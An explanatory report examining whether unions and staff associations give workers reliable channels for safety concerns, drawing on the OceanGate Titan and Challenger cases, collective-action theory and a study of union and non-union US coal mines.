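# Whether unions and staff associations give workers reliable ways to raise safety concerns

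## How a safety concern reaches someone who can act

Unions and staff associations let workers deal with an employer as a group instead of one at a time. Most people know them for bargaining over pay, but they also pass on warnings about danger. Whether they do this reliably, and better than a worker could alone, has long been a question in mining, manufacturing, nuclear power and aviation. Staff at artificial intelligence companies have more recently begun to ask it about their own work.

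The person nearest a hazard usually has the least power to remove it. A fitter may hear a pump knocking but have no authority to shut the plant, while the manager who does is too far away to hear it. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that feeling they have little power relative to others at work is a key reason employees withhold concerns. Their research, summarised by NYU Stern, included a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey across many industries.

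In this report, a safety concern is a worker's belief, stated or not, that something at work could seriously harm workers or others. A channel is any route by which that concern reaches someone who can act on it, such as a manager, a committee, a regulator or a newspaper.

### The institutions

A union is an organisation of workers that is independent of their employer and represents them in dealings with it. In Great Britain, a public official called the Certification Officer decides whether a union has proved its independence. The Certification Officer's *Apply for a Certificate of Independence* sets out the legal test, which is that the union must not be controlled by an employer or liable to interference from one.

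A staff association represents one employer's staff or one profession, and may or may not bargain over pay. The single-employer kind usually starts with the employer's approval and support, according to Legal Island's *The Role, Responsibilities and Rights of Staff Associations*, an Irish guide, and employers often use it to keep a union out. But the name alone doesn't show whether an association is independent. The Certification Officer will certify a body that began with an employer's encouragement if it has since become independent.

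An employer recognises a union when it accepts, voluntarily or under legal compulsion, that the union bargains for a group of workers. Acas, Britain's public conciliation service, calls that group the bargaining unit. According to the Central Arbitration Committee's *Statutory recognition* guidance, compulsory recognition in Britain covers only pay, hours and holidays. Safety is handled separately, through safety representatives whom a recognised union may appoint from among the employees.

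A safety representative is a worker whom a union or colleagues choose to speak for them about hazards. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes the role as independent of management. Any representative can raise dangers with the employer, attend training and talk to government inspectors. Only union-appointed representatives have a legal right to investigate accidents, inspect the workplace and request a safety committee, according to HSE's *Workforce-elected representatives*. An employer may let other representatives do these things but does not have to. HSE tells employers to take representatives' views into account and to explain their reasons, which leaves the decision with the employer.

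A joint safety committee is a regular meeting of managers and worker representatives about hazards. Some employers handle this work in a general staff council instead, and HSE's *Consulting with representatives* warns them against adding safety to an agenda too long to cover it properly. The International Labour Organization's *Worker Participation in Health and Safety Matters* describes the international standard, Recommendation 164, which goes a little further than consultation. Under it, workers' safety delegates and committees should be able to contribute to the decisions themselves.

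A company hotline, one of two common channels that need no union, takes reports from employees, often anonymously, and passes them to management for review. Hotlines are heavily used. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports at more than 1,000 listed American firms. But a caller who disagrees with the outcome has nobody inside the process to take the matter further.

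Workers can take a safety concern to a regulator without going through their employer. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) accepts confidential complaints from workers or their representatives, and OSHA's *File a Complaint* advises that a signed complaint is more likely to lead to an on-site inspection. Under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, a representative of employees can sign a formal complaint, so a union can sign for a worker who doesn't want to. The union can also ask a month later whether anyone has fixed the problem, which is hard for an anonymous caller to do.

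Retaliation is punishment of a worker for raising a concern. The test in OSHA's *Know Your Rights* is whether the employer's action would discourage a reasonable employee from speaking up. Dismissal plainly would, and leaving someone out of important meetings might. In OSHA's example, a worker tells her employer that she has reported a fire hazard, and a few days later the employer refuses her a shift swap, though everyone else can still swap shifts.

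### Four steps from hazard to repair

Resolving a safety concern takes four steps, whatever the channel. Someone must notice the hazard, that person must state the concern, someone with authority must receive it, and someone must deal with the hazard.

Imagine a cold store that uses ammonia for refrigeration, where a pressure-relief valve has corroded shut.

- **Noticing fails.** The valve sits behind a rack, nobody on the shift has had the training to check it, and so nobody knows.
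- **Stating fails.** A night fitter spots the corrosion, but his contract comes up for renewal on Friday and he keeps quiet.
- **Receiving fails.** He tells his supervisor, who has no budget for valves and writes a line in a logbook that no manager opens.
- **Dealing with it fails.** The site manager reads the logbook, agrees with every word and puts off the repair until summer, because draining the system would cost a week's orders.

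The valve is equally dangerous in all four versions, but the remedies have little in common. Training would help workers who don't notice the valve, but it wouldn't reduce the manager's pressure to fill orders.

Workers commonly seem to keep quiet about problems they know of. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees who were also part-time business students and worked in fields such as consulting, finance and advertising. Of these, 34 recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. Their most common reason was fear that others would see or label them negatively and that this would damage relationships they valued. The study suggests that people can stay silent even when their jobs are not at risk. However, many of the issues they kept quiet about concerned a colleague's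 or boss's performance, so the study can't show how often workers fail to report physical hazards such as an unsafe mine roof.

A concern can also fail after someone has stated it clearly and in writing. In June 2023 OceanGate's submersible Titan imploded on a dive to the wreck of the Titanic, killing five people. The man responsible for safe operations at the company had inspected the vessel five years earlier. The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes what happened next. On 18 January 2018 he submitted a report listing 26 components that needed correction or further attention, and he wanted no trials until the company had addressed them. The next day he spent two hours arguing his case to the chief executive, Stockton Rush, and other senior staff. OceanGate fired him on 23 January.

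He then went outside the company, filing a retaliation complaint with OSHA on 6 February. According to the BBC's *Oceangate's Titan whistleblower*, officials told him that the case was urgent because it involved public safety. An OSHA investigator emailed a Coast Guard officer about it on 26 February, but a later forensic search found that the officer never received the email. The investigator had a backlog, and in June OceanGate sued the whistleblower. OSHA still had not begun its investigation in December, when the whistleblower withdrew his complaint because the legal fight and the lack of progress had worn him down.

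The Coast Guard board called this a missed opportunity, and thought that early intervention might have led OceanGate to comply with regulations or give up its Titanic plans. That is reasonable, but nobody can show that repairing those 26 components would have saved anyone, because the hull that imploded was not the one he had inspected. OceanGate took the earlier hull out of service in 2019 after a pilot found a crack in it. The board's finding about the company is firmer. It listed as one of the primary causes of the disaster OceanGate's use of firings, and the threat of firing, to discourage staff and contractors from expressing safety concerns.

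Two other episodes in the same investigation bear on whether it helps to have more people raise a concern. In 2018 more than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter urging Rush to put safety first and follow established industry practice. The rules of the Marine Technology Society, a professional body, prevented the letter from going out in the society's name, but Rush received it and phoned the person who had started it. OceanGate continued crewed test dives that year. In the spring of 2019 the company's own director of engineering refused to approve a dive to the Titanic, and this time Rush gave way and scheduled more tests. Far more people had backed the letter, but the director could withhold an approval that Rush wanted, at least until OceanGate fired him too in July.

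### What "reliable" means

A reliable channel works even when a concern is unwelcome, the employer is under commercial pressure, or staff and management are on bad terms. Almost any channel works when the problem is cheap to fix and the boss is glad to hear of it, so good results in years without these difficulties are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem.

English law has a version of this test. In a 1979 case about a staff association at the drug company Squibb, the judge Lord Denning held that one must imagine a future disagreement between the employer and the association, however unlikely, and ask what pressure the employer could apply. One of his questions was "What facilities could they withdraw?"

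The Certification Officer (2001) refused a certificate of independence to the News International Staff Association, a body at the newspaper publisher News International. Both the association and the company had wanted the certificate. But the association had grown out of a committee whose members management had appointed, and personnel staff had until recently attended its meetings and taken the minutes. It relied on a £250,000 trust fund from the company, which it would lose if it merged with another union. Every employee was automatically a member, and nobody paid a subscription. The association had no list of its members, so the company sent out its post.

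The Certification Officer had no doubt that the company would go on sending the association's post, but it might one day object to the contents, such as a warning about a hazard that management would prefer to keep quiet. The association could point to good pay awards, which even the rival unions that opposed its application did not dispute. But the Certification Officer thought the employer might have agreed to them readily because it wanted the association to look effective.

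Every applicant for a certificate of independence, whether a staff association or a full union, must show that it could still function if the employer withdrew its resources. Hotlines would struggle to show this. Boise State University's *The Whistleblowing Paradox* (2026) finds that company reporting systems have a mixed record and work only under conditions most organisations fail to create. Independence stops an employer from closing the channel, but the employer can still hear the concern and do nothing.

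### Danger to workers and danger to others

Members fund their union and elect its officers, so it responds to threats to them without having to be persuaded. Threats to passengers, a plant's neighbours or the public have a weaker claim on its attention. The difference hardly matters when members share the danger, as pilots do with their passengers. It matters more when a worker fits a faulty part to an aircraft, because the fault endangers the people who fly in it but not the worker. The interests of members and the public can also conflict. Closing a leaking plant, for example, protects its neighbours but may cost members their wages.

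Much of the law also focuses on harm to workers. British safety representatives investigate complaints about the health, safety and welfare of the employees they represent. OSHA's test for a formal complaint depends largely on whether a violation exposes employees to physical harm. In the Titan case, paying customers faced most of the danger, but the complaint that reached OSHA was about a man's dismissal, under a statute that protects seamen from retaliation, and the danger to customers was only background.

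Evidence that unions make work safer for their own members is therefore weaker evidence that they reduce dangers to outsiders. A union needs a further reason to take up a danger that doesn't threaten its members. It may well have one, since members can care about strangers and may face blame or prosecution when strangers die.

### Why more reports can mean less danger

Comparing incident counts before and after a channel is introduced, or with and without one, is an unreliable way to judge it, because a good channel changes the count. Workers who trust the channel report more, so recorded injuries rise even though the workplace may be getting safer. A firm that frightens its staff can record few injuries because they don't report them. A difference in recorded injuries that comes from what people report rather than what happens is called reporting bias.

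A detected error rate depends both on how many errors people make and on how willing they are to admit them. Amy Edmondson ran into this problem in the 1990s as a doctoral student studying drug errors in hospitals. She expected well-led units to make fewer mistakes. But in her small sample of eight units, detected error rates were higher where staff rated their nurse manager and their unit more highly, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*. She later told a meeting of the Association of American Medical Colleges that the better teams may not have made more mistakes, but may just have been more willing to talk about them.

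The hotline study supports the same conclusion on a far larger scale. Stubben and Welch compared firms by how actively employees used the reporting system, as summarised in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). An increase in use of one standard deviation, a measure of the typical difference between firms, was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4 per cent less paid in settlements. If reports simply tracked wrongdoing, the firms with more of them should have faced more lawsuits. However, more profitable firms tended to use their systems more, and firms with weaker corporate governance used theirs less, so good management may explain both the reports and the fewer lawsuits. The lawsuits also covered much besides safety.

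The best protection against reporting bias is to look at harm that is hard to omit from the records, such as a death rather than a strained back. *Coal Mine Safety* (Morantz, 2013) found that unionised American mines had fewer deaths and traumatic injuries than other mines, but more reported injuries in total.

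## Why a group may notice and say what one worker does not

The contrast between union and non-union mines may mean that belonging to a group changes what workers notice and are willing to say. Economists and sociologists have proposed several reasons why it might, though some of these could lead a group to keep quiet together.

### Leaving or speaking up

A worker who thinks a site is dangerous can quit, or stay and try to change it. In a 1970 book, the economist Albert Hirschman called quitting "exit" and trying to change an organisation from within "voice". His third term, "loyalty", means an attachment that makes leaving harder, so a loyal worker stays longer and has more reason to speak.

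Exit is a poor way to report a hazard. An employer can learn from a resignation that somebody was unhappy, but not that a relief valve has corroded shut. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1980), a later essay named after the book, Hirschman contrasts the detail that voice supplies with "the bareness and blankness of silent exit". Sometimes an employer doesn't even learn that people are unhappy. Hirschman describes dissatisfied customers who circulate among equally bad suppliers, so each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them. If workers moved between equally dangerous building sites in the same way, the contractors wouldn't learn that they were unhappy either.

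Exit also gives the most influence to the workers who can leave most easily. In *What Do Unions Do?*, Richard Freeman and James Medoff (1984) argue that a firm without a union responds mainly to its "marginal" worker, the one who might leave if conditions got slightly worse. That worker is generally young and able to find another job. The firm can largely ignore older workers, whose skills and accumulated rights tie them to it. This is bad for safety, because someone who has worked at a plant for twenty years may know its faults best. A union's elected leaders have more reason to listen to older workers because they need their votes too.

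### Who pays for the complaint

Freeman and Medoff's central argument is that safety at work is a public good, like street lighting. *Compulsory Unionism*, a 1982 article in the Cato Journal, defines a public good as one that many people can consume at once and whose supplier can't feasibly exclude those who haven't paid. If one worker complains about dust and the air gets cleaner, everyone on the shift breathes it, so each worker has a reason to wait for somebody else to complain. Freeman and Medoff call this the temptation to "let Harry do it".

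Suppose a ventilation repair is worth $500 to each of 200 workers, but whoever asks for it has a one-in-ten chance of losing $50,000 in wages, an expected cost of $5,000. That is ten times what the repair is worth to any one worker, so nobody asks, and together they forgo $100,000. If all 200 shared the expected cost, each would pay $25 for a benefit of $500.

The expected cost of speaking up has to fall below $500, a cut of more than nine-tenths, before a purely self-interested worker says anything. A law that halved the cost would still leave the speaker $2,000 worse off. A union deals with this problem by collecting the $25 from each worker as dues and using the money to employ an official whom the company can't dismiss, or to support a member who loses pay. It may also reduce the total cost, because an employer can punish one awkward worker far more easily than 200.

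The weakest assumption here is that workers care only about themselves. The speaker's colleagues would gain $99,500 from the repair. A worker who valued a colleague's dollar at only five cents would count that as $4,975, add their own $500 gain, and speak up. Most people probably care about their workmates more than that, so on these figures selfishness alone doesn't explain much silence.

Doubt about whether speaking up will work explains more of workers' silence. If a complaint has only one chance in ten of getting the repair made, the expected gain is $50 to the speaker and $9,950 to everyone else. For speaking up to seem worthwhile, the speaker would now have to value each dollar colleagues gain at about fifty cents, which is a lot to ask. So a union that management finds hard to ignore could bring out concerns that workers would otherwise think pointless to raise, even if it did not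 protect them from punishment.

David Lewin, a scholar of industrial relations, objects that Freeman and Medoff's account stresses voice and plays down power, which he says no theory of conflict at work can do without. Freeman and Medoff do say that the results depend on how management responds. But employers that want to know about hazards will respond very differently to the same well-argued complaint than employers that don't, and the union needs some way to penalize the second kind for refusing.

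### What ten people know

Workers often hold back because they aren't sure anything is wrong. A fitter may hear a pump knocking but know that pumps often knock harmlessly, and that raising a false alarm looks foolish. Several uncertain people can sometimes reach a firmer view together than any of them could alone, and probability theory can be used to calculate how much firmer.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pumps, 20 are faulty and 980 are sound. A worker has a 20 per cent chance of hearing a knock from a faulty pump and a 5 per cent chance of hearing one from a sound pump. A worker who listened to every pump once would expect to hear a knock from 4 faulty pumps and 49 sound ones. A single knock therefore raises the chance that a pump is faulty from 2 per cent to about 7.5 per cent (4 in 53), so a worker who concluded from it that the pump was faulty would probably be wrong.

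Now suppose that ten workers listen to the same pump independently and exactly three hear a knock. Each worker is four times as likely to hear a knock if the fault is real, so the three knocks multiply the odds of a fault by 64. The seven workers who heard nothing multiply the odds by about 0.3. Together, the ten observations multiply the starting odds of 2 to 98 by about 19, which makes the chance of a fault about 28 per cent, high enough that few managers would run the pump without opening it up.

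It matters that the workers' reports are independent. If two of the three workers are only repeating what the third told them, there is only one observation, and the chance stays near 7.5 per cent. A rumour in the canteen can therefore sound like overwhelming evidence even when it rests on what one person heard.

Reports from workers who listened and heard nothing also matter. If one worker hears a knock and nine others who listened just as carefully do not, the chance of a fault drops to about 1.7 per cent, slightly below its starting value. A hotline collects only the reports of a knock, but a safety representative can also ask the other nine workers, and so can find evidence that a pump is sound as well as evidence that it is faulty.

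The ten observations can come from different weeks and different buildings. One worker may hear a knock in a pump in March, and another may hear one at a sister plant in October. The two may never meet, but a union with members at both sites can put their reports together and keep them on file after both workers have retired. It can also pay an engineer to study the reports, which few workers could afford to do alone. Where the law gives union representatives the right to inspect, as in Britain, the union can have somebody look inside the pump.

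A good employer can do all of this too, often with better records and more engineers. The union has an advantage only when workers would tell their representative something they wouldn't tell their manager. In a firm where people talk freely to managers, that may be rare.

### Self-doubt, silence and habit

People also trust their own judgement more when someone else has noticed the same thing. In *Information Escrows* (2012), Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic argue, mainly about sexual harassment, that someone who is unsure whether what happened to them was really wrong may become willing to complain on learning that others objected to the same behaviour. A worker who can't decide whether a vibration is dangerous or merely unpleasant is in a similar position.

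Whole workforces can fall silent, as well as individuals. *Organizational silence* (Morrison and Milliken, 2000) uses its title to mean the widespread withholding of information about possible problems, and argues that employees form a shared belief about speaking up by talking to each other. *Sounds of Silence*, their shorter version of the paper, explains how that belief can be wrong. A colleague disagrees with the boss and soon afterwards misses an expected promotion. The two events may be unrelated, but employees tell each other that dissent ended a career. Or management ignores a few suggestions, and people conclude that it ignores all of them.

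A union could correct such stories, because its officials may know what actually happened to the last five people who complained. But it could also reinforce them, if Morrison and Milliken are right. They expect shared beliefs to be strongest among people who resemble one another, have worked together for a long time and have jobs that require constant contact. That is a fair description of many union branches. If members already believe that complaining is useless, monthly meetings may make them surer of it.

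People can also stay silent because they have got so used to a danger that they no longer see it as one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, after studying the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold could weaken the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints, and advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers, under pressure from NASA, overruled them. Challenger lifted off at 36°F and broke up 73 seconds later, killing all seven crew.

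Vaughan found a long series of decisions that had each seemed reasonable to the people making them, rather than the knowing rule-breaking by managers she had expected. In *System Effects*, she explains why the warnings alarmed no one. When a flight with damaged O-rings was followed by one with little or no damage, the engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected a repeat, while others happened so often that they came to look like proof that the machine was behaving as predicted. NASA similarly treated the insulating foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank, until a piece of it fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

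According to Vaughan, everyone at NASA knew about the O-rings and the foam, so another hotline would have given the agency no new information. NASA lacked somebody able to challenge its view that the damage was acceptable. Its safety staff depended on the agency for money and authority, and they couldn't run independent tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently, and it never heard about problems that the engineers didn't consider serious. After Challenger, a presidential commission called for a safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety across the agency. NASA created the office without the authority, and safety offices at its centres still got their money from the activities they oversaw. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later found that the safety staff had not spoken up and so could not act as a check.

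In principle, a union branch could have what each of NASA's two safety bodies lacked, because its members are on site every day and they fund it. But the members have lived with the same leaking seal as long as their managers have, and may be just as used to it.

### Tested and untested explanations

Morantz reports that earlier scholars had documented some of these advantages in unions, which teach workers about hazards, press employers to remove known ones, and bring more attention from regulators. It has been much harder to show that this activity reduces injuries. Most of the studies she reviews, in industries from construction to forest products, found no statistically significant safety benefit from unions.

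Those disappointing results may reflect problems with the data more than the effect of unions. Reporting bias can hide a real improvement, and workers in dangerous workplaces may be more likely to join a union, which would make unions look harmful in a simple comparison. Even a clear fall in injuries would not show which mechanism caused it, because injuries could fall by the same amount whether the union pooled workers' observations or simply frightened the employer.

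The explanations based on information and psychology are mostly inferred from work on other subjects. The pump example is arithmetic. Morrison and Milliken built a theory of organisations in general, Vaughan studied a space agency, and Ayres and Unkovic worked from a simulation. None of them set out to compare workplaces with and without a union. It seems likely that corroboration gives a hesitant worker confidence, and that outsiders notice what insiders have stopped seeing, but it is unknown how often a union provides corroboration or an outside view.

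### Matching reports without a union

Workers could get some of this corroboration from an information escrow, a computer system that holds a confidential report and passes it on only when certain conditions are met. In Ayres and Unkovic's main example, a student deposits a complaint about a professor, and the escrow forwards it to the university only if at least one other person complains about him, so nobody has to come forward alone. Depositors don't know whether anyone else has complained, so unless they collude, a second report is unlikely to be a copy of the first, and the pump calculation depends on that independence.

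To test whether an escrow would bring more cases to light, Ayres and Unkovic simulated a university in which offending professors harass between one and four students. They assumed that 10 per cent of victims would complain openly if there were no escrow, that 5 per cent of those would use the escrow instead, and that 15 per cent of the victims who would otherwise stay silent would deposit a report. When the escrow forwarded reports once two named the same professor, the share of harassers who faced an investigation rose from 27.3 to 31.2 per cent. Around 74 per cent of deposits were never matched. Professors who had harassed only one student became slightly less likely to face an investigation, because some of their victims used the escrow instead of complaining directly to the university.

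The researchers guessed the inputs after informally asking professors and students, and the result depends on those guesses. When they assumed that 70 per cent of victims would complain openly anyway, the escrow slightly reduced the number of investigations. Raising the trigger to three left 97.1 per cent of deposits unmatched. An escrow is therefore most useful where people seldom report and more than one person is likely to know about the problem.

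Ayres and Unkovic suggest using escrows for whistleblowing too, including some that would release matched reports to a newspaper, and a few services have since offered escrows to technology workers. Escrows suit physical hazards less well than harassment. In the earlier example of ten workers and a pump, if everyone who hears a knock reports it and a single report triggers an inspection, the company will open 89 per cent of faulty pumps and 40 per cent of sound ones. If an inspection requires two reports, it will open only 9 per cent of the sound pumps but also only 62 per cent of the faulty ones. That trade-off could make sense when a false report would ruin an innocent person's reputation, but it is a bad one when a false report takes an hour with a spanner to check and a missed fault could kill somebody.

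A union representative can act on one report without waiting for a matching one. If a worker says a pump is knocking, the representative can ask the rest of the shift about it without saying who raised it, and can go back to the manager if nothing happens. But people who have just been asked about a knocking pump are more likely to remember one, so their answers are weaker evidence than ten independent reports would be.

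### The case against unions as safety channels

The argument so far depends on a union existing and wanting to raise the concern. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson gave a reason to doubt that large groups will organise at all. In the ventilation example, a worker who keeps the $25 still gets the repair if the other 199 pay. A selfish worker would therefore leave joining the union to others, just as they might leave a complaint to others, and if everyone does this there is no union.

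Unions deal with this partly through contracts that require everyone they represent to pay, where the law allows it, and partly through members-only benefits such as legal help. Hirschman is more hopeful, arguing that people don't always find taking part a burden and that working for a cause can be the next best thing to winning it. He expects this particularly where the public interest is involved. Car buyers who dislike the styling go elsewhere, for example, but they complain if there is a safety problem. However, he also says that people's appetite for public action rises and falls sharply. Angry workers may fill a union meeting after a fatal accident, but someone still has to check the valves in years without one.

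A union may also give up safety for something its members want more. Freeman and Medoff see it as a strength that unions add up everyone's preferences, but members have preferences about money too. If a repair is worth $500 to each of the 200 workers and they are offered a $600 bonus each instead, they should take the bonus. Freeman and Medoff also note that unions sometimes moderate their wage demands to preserve jobs, and a union that feared closure might well moderate its safety demands too. Minimum legal standards prevent bargaining over some hazards. For the rest, the usual defence is that the people who bear the risk are entitled to make this bargain, and that a union helps them understand what they are agreeing to. That would be reasonable if only members were at risk, but passengers and neighbours can be at risk too, and they have no vote.

 

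Unions also defend members accused of carelessness, including some whose mistakes have put colleagues in danger. Members can contest a manager's decision through grievance and arbitration procedures, and a manager who expects a long dispute may leave an unsafe worker in place. But people who expect a fair hearing have less reason to hide their errors, and Edmondson's study of hospital units suggests that frightened staff can conceal a great deal. The colleagues in danger are usually members too, so the union has its own reasons to limit how far it defends an accused member. Airlines and pilots' unions are among those who have argued over how far this protection should extend.

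Union leaders can grow too close to management, and critics have accused mine-union leaders, among others, of doing so. In Freeman and Medoff's worst case, management cooperates with racketeers who suppress democracy in the union and offer the employer "sweetheart" contracts. Ordinary friendliness could do some of the same damage if an official drops a complaint to keep a useful relationship, even in a union that takes no money from the employer. Members can vote such leaders out or take the hazard to a regulator themselves, but elections help only if someone runs against the incumbent and members know about the dropped complaint.

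Shared blind spots are harder to address, because nobody involved is behaving badly. In her book on Challenger, quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, Vaughan writes that engineers and managers together came to define the situation in a way that let them carry on. A union of those engineers might have defined it the same way. A national union has some protection if it can compare plants or send in an expert who has never seen the place before. But if it relies on the local branch to judge what is serious, it will have the same problem as NASA's outside panel.

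### What to look for in real industries

These theories predict different things, so some of them can be checked against what happened in particular industries. If the main problem is that safety is a public good, unions should make the most difference in large workplaces. Silence about the ventilation costs 20 workers $10,000 in total and 2,000 workers $1 million, but each worker's own incentive to speak is $500 in both cases. Unions should also help more with shared dangers, such as bad air, than with a faulty tool that threatens only its user.

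If fear of dismissal matters more, the difference between union and non-union workplaces should narrow when equally good jobs are easy to find, because workers then have little to fear from losing the one they have. Strong legal protection for individuals should narrow it too.

The pooling argument implies that unions will do best with scattered and ambiguous symptoms, and that a union covering many sites will catch problems that a single-site staff association misses. Normalisation of deviance suggests that even well-organised workplaces will sometimes fail to raise problems, especially slow, familiar ones that have not yet hurt anyone. It also suggests that newcomers and outside inspectors will be the ones who raise them.

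If Lewin is right about power, workers may raise many concerns through a weak union, but employers will make repairs mainly where the union can withhold something they need, as OceanGate's director of engineering did when he refused to approve a dive. And if unions do trade safety for jobs, they should warn less when a plant is in danger of closing, which is also when an employer is most tempted to put off maintenance.

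## Coal mines in the United States

Coal is a good industry for testing what unions do for safety, because miners share their worst dangers and the American government has recorded injuries at each mine for decades. In an underground mine, one spark in bad air can kill everyone on the shift. The dominant union, the United Mine Workers of America (UMWA), has campaigned on safety since 1890. Morantz notes that three of the eleven points in its first constitution, adopted that year, called for better safety and health, but members have not always been able to rely on the union.

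### The union president at Farmington

On 20 November 1968 an explosion killed 78 miners in the Consolidation Coal Company's No. 9 mine, near Farmington, West Virginia. The mine was unionised, and the UMWA's president, Tony Boyle, was the person best placed to question the company. He came to the site and told reporters that Consolidation was one of the better companies to work with on safety, and that explosions were a danger that came with mining.

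Early in 1969 about 40,000 West Virginia miners struck without their union's authorisation until the state agreed to compensate victims of black lung, a disease caused by coal dust. Later that year Joseph Yablonski, a union official, ran against the union's president, Tony Boyle. He campaigned partly on safety and lost. Three weeks after the vote, gunmen murdered Yablonski, his wife and his daughter, and a jury eventually convicted Boyle of ordering the killings. A federal court threw out the election because of fraud. In a new vote in December 1972, members replaced Boyle with Arnold Miller, a former miner with black lung who ran as the candidate of the reform group Miners for Democracy.

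So a union can block its members' concerns, and an election may be a slow remedy. It took four years and a court order to remove Boyle. The unauthorised strike got its result within weeks because the strikers didn't need their president's permission. Congress also acted faster than the union. In December 1969 it passed the Coal Act, which prepared the way for comprehensive federal safety enforcement in every coal mine.

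### Committees, inspectors and the power to stop work

By the 1980s the UMWA had safety staff in Washington, regional representatives who dealt with the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), and a health and safety committee at each mine. The committees inspect the mine themselves and accompany MSHA's inspectors. They also follow the operator's appeals against citations, train miners and take up individual complaints.

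In extreme cases a committee can shut down a hazardous section of the mine. This power comes from the union's national contract with coal operators, not from the law. If the committee believes a danger is imminent and recommends withdrawing the miners, the employer must do so at once and can dispute the decision afterwards. A committee member who uses the power arbitrarily can lose his place on the committee, which gives members a reason not to claim a danger they don't believe exists.

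The Mine Act of 1977, which strengthened the 1969 law, gives the committees' work legal backing. A miners' representative with reasonable grounds to suspect a violation or an imminent danger can make a written demand for an immediate inspection, and the operator's copy leaves out the names. A representative can also accompany the inspector around the mine, and one who works there keeps his normal pay during the inspection. Operators may not punish miners for raising safety complaints. If a miner says he was fired for complaining, and MSHA finds that the allegation is not frivolous, it must seek his temporary reinstatement while the case continues.

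Non-union miners have all these rights too. Any two miners can name a representative, who can be a colleague or even the UMWA. After a 2010 explosion at Upper Big Branch, a non-union mine in West Virginia, miners there named the UMWA, which took part in MSHA's investigation as their representative. If nobody has named a representative, an individual miner can request the inspection, and the inspector consults some of the miners instead of taking a representative along.

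Non-union miners are not covered by the contract, so they have no committee with the power to close a section. They have also used the law less. David Weil's research on the early 1980s, cited by Morantz, found that union mines were more likely to have named a representative. MSHA also inspected union mines more often, gave them less time to correct violations and fined them more for each one.

### The early studies

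The first studies to compare union and non-union mines after the Coal Act found no safety benefit. Two, using data from 1973 to 1975, found significantly more disabling injuries at union mines than at comparable non-union ones. In 1984, Appleton and Baker reported the same pattern for total injuries and for relatively serious ones at 213 Appalachian mines in 1978. They suggested that the cause might be lower motivation among union miners or the union's job-bidding system, which lets miners apply for other posts at the mine.

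A National Research Council study of 1978 to 1980 concluded that unions made no difference to safety. Union mines had more injuries, but the gap disappeared when the researchers left out the kinds of injury that mines reported inconsistently. Union mines also had fewer deaths, but not once the researchers allowed for mine size.

Morantz gives several reasons for doubting these results. Injury reporting before 1978 was extremely poor, and Appleton and Baker covered less than a tenth of the mines active in the year they studied. The 1970s were also a bad decade to look for cooperation on safety. Bituminous mines had 414 strikes in 1978 alone, a year that Appleton and Baker had treated as strike-free.

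### Deaths and injuries from 1993 to 2010

Morantz's study covers 2,635 underground mines that produced bituminous coal, the most common kind, at some time between 1993 and 2010. Of these, 355 were unionised for at least part of the period. She compared injuries per hour worked, adjusting for differences such as the mines' size, age, productivity, mining method and past safety penalties. She used negative binomial regression, a method for analysing counts of uncommon events that vary more than chance would produce.

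The results are incidence rate ratios, where 1 means union mines have as many injuries per hour worked as similar non-union mines, 0.8 means 20 per cent fewer, and 1.2 means 20 per cent more. The adjusted ratios in the table are Morantz's main results from public data. The raw ratios are rough calculations from the injury totals and average workforces she reports, and adjust only for hours worked.

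| Outcome | Number at union mines | Number at non-union mines | Raw ratio | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 75 | 278 | 0.48 | 0.346 |
| Traumatic injuries | 8,820 | 20,409 | 0.77 | 0.765 |
| All injuries | 29,326 | 48,776 | 1.07 | 1.148 |
| Non-traumatic injuries | 20,506 | 28,367 | 1.28 | 1.351 |

Traumatic injuries are sudden and visible, such as fractures, amputations and burns, and Morantz counts deaths among them. Union mines had about 23 per cent fewer traumatic injuries than similar non-union mines (plausible range 14 to 32 per cent) and about 65 per cent fewer deaths (29 to 83 per cent). The estimate for deaths is much less certain because deaths are rare. The raw figures also show a lower death rate at union mines, with roughly 27 deaths per 100,000 years of full-time work, compared with 56 at non-union mines.

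### What the extra injuries mean

Union mines also recorded 35 per cent more non-traumatic injuries, such as strained backs, which outnumber traumatic ones. The adjusted ratios rise from deaths to strained backs, as injuries get easier to leave out of the records. The most likely explanation is that union mines are safer and also report more of their injuries. If they were only safer, all four ratios should be below 1, and if they only reported more, the ratio for deaths should be close to 1.

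The gap in reporting could be large. If unions reduce non-traumatic injuries, such as strained backs, by as much as they reduce fractures, the ratio for non-traumatic injuries should be 0.765. The reported ratio is 1.351, which makes union mines look more dangerous. To produce that difference, a non-union mine would have to record only about 57 of every 100 non-traumatic injuries that a union mine would record.

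Some of the extra injuries may have other explanations. Some researchers suspect that union miners exaggerate minor complaints because they have less to fear from making a claim. Union miners are also older, and older workers might well have more bad backs. A small national survey put the median age in 2010 at 51 for union miners and 45.5 for non-union miners. Neither explanation would account for the lower number of deaths.

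### How far to trust the result

The benefit varied with mine size. Unions had no clear effect on traumatic injuries in either of the two smallest quarters of mines, but the ratio was 0.815 in the third quarter and 0.697 among the largest mines. We would expect this pattern if safety is a public good. Morantz suggests more simply that unions in small mines may struggle to keep a committee active and send someone to accompany every inspector.

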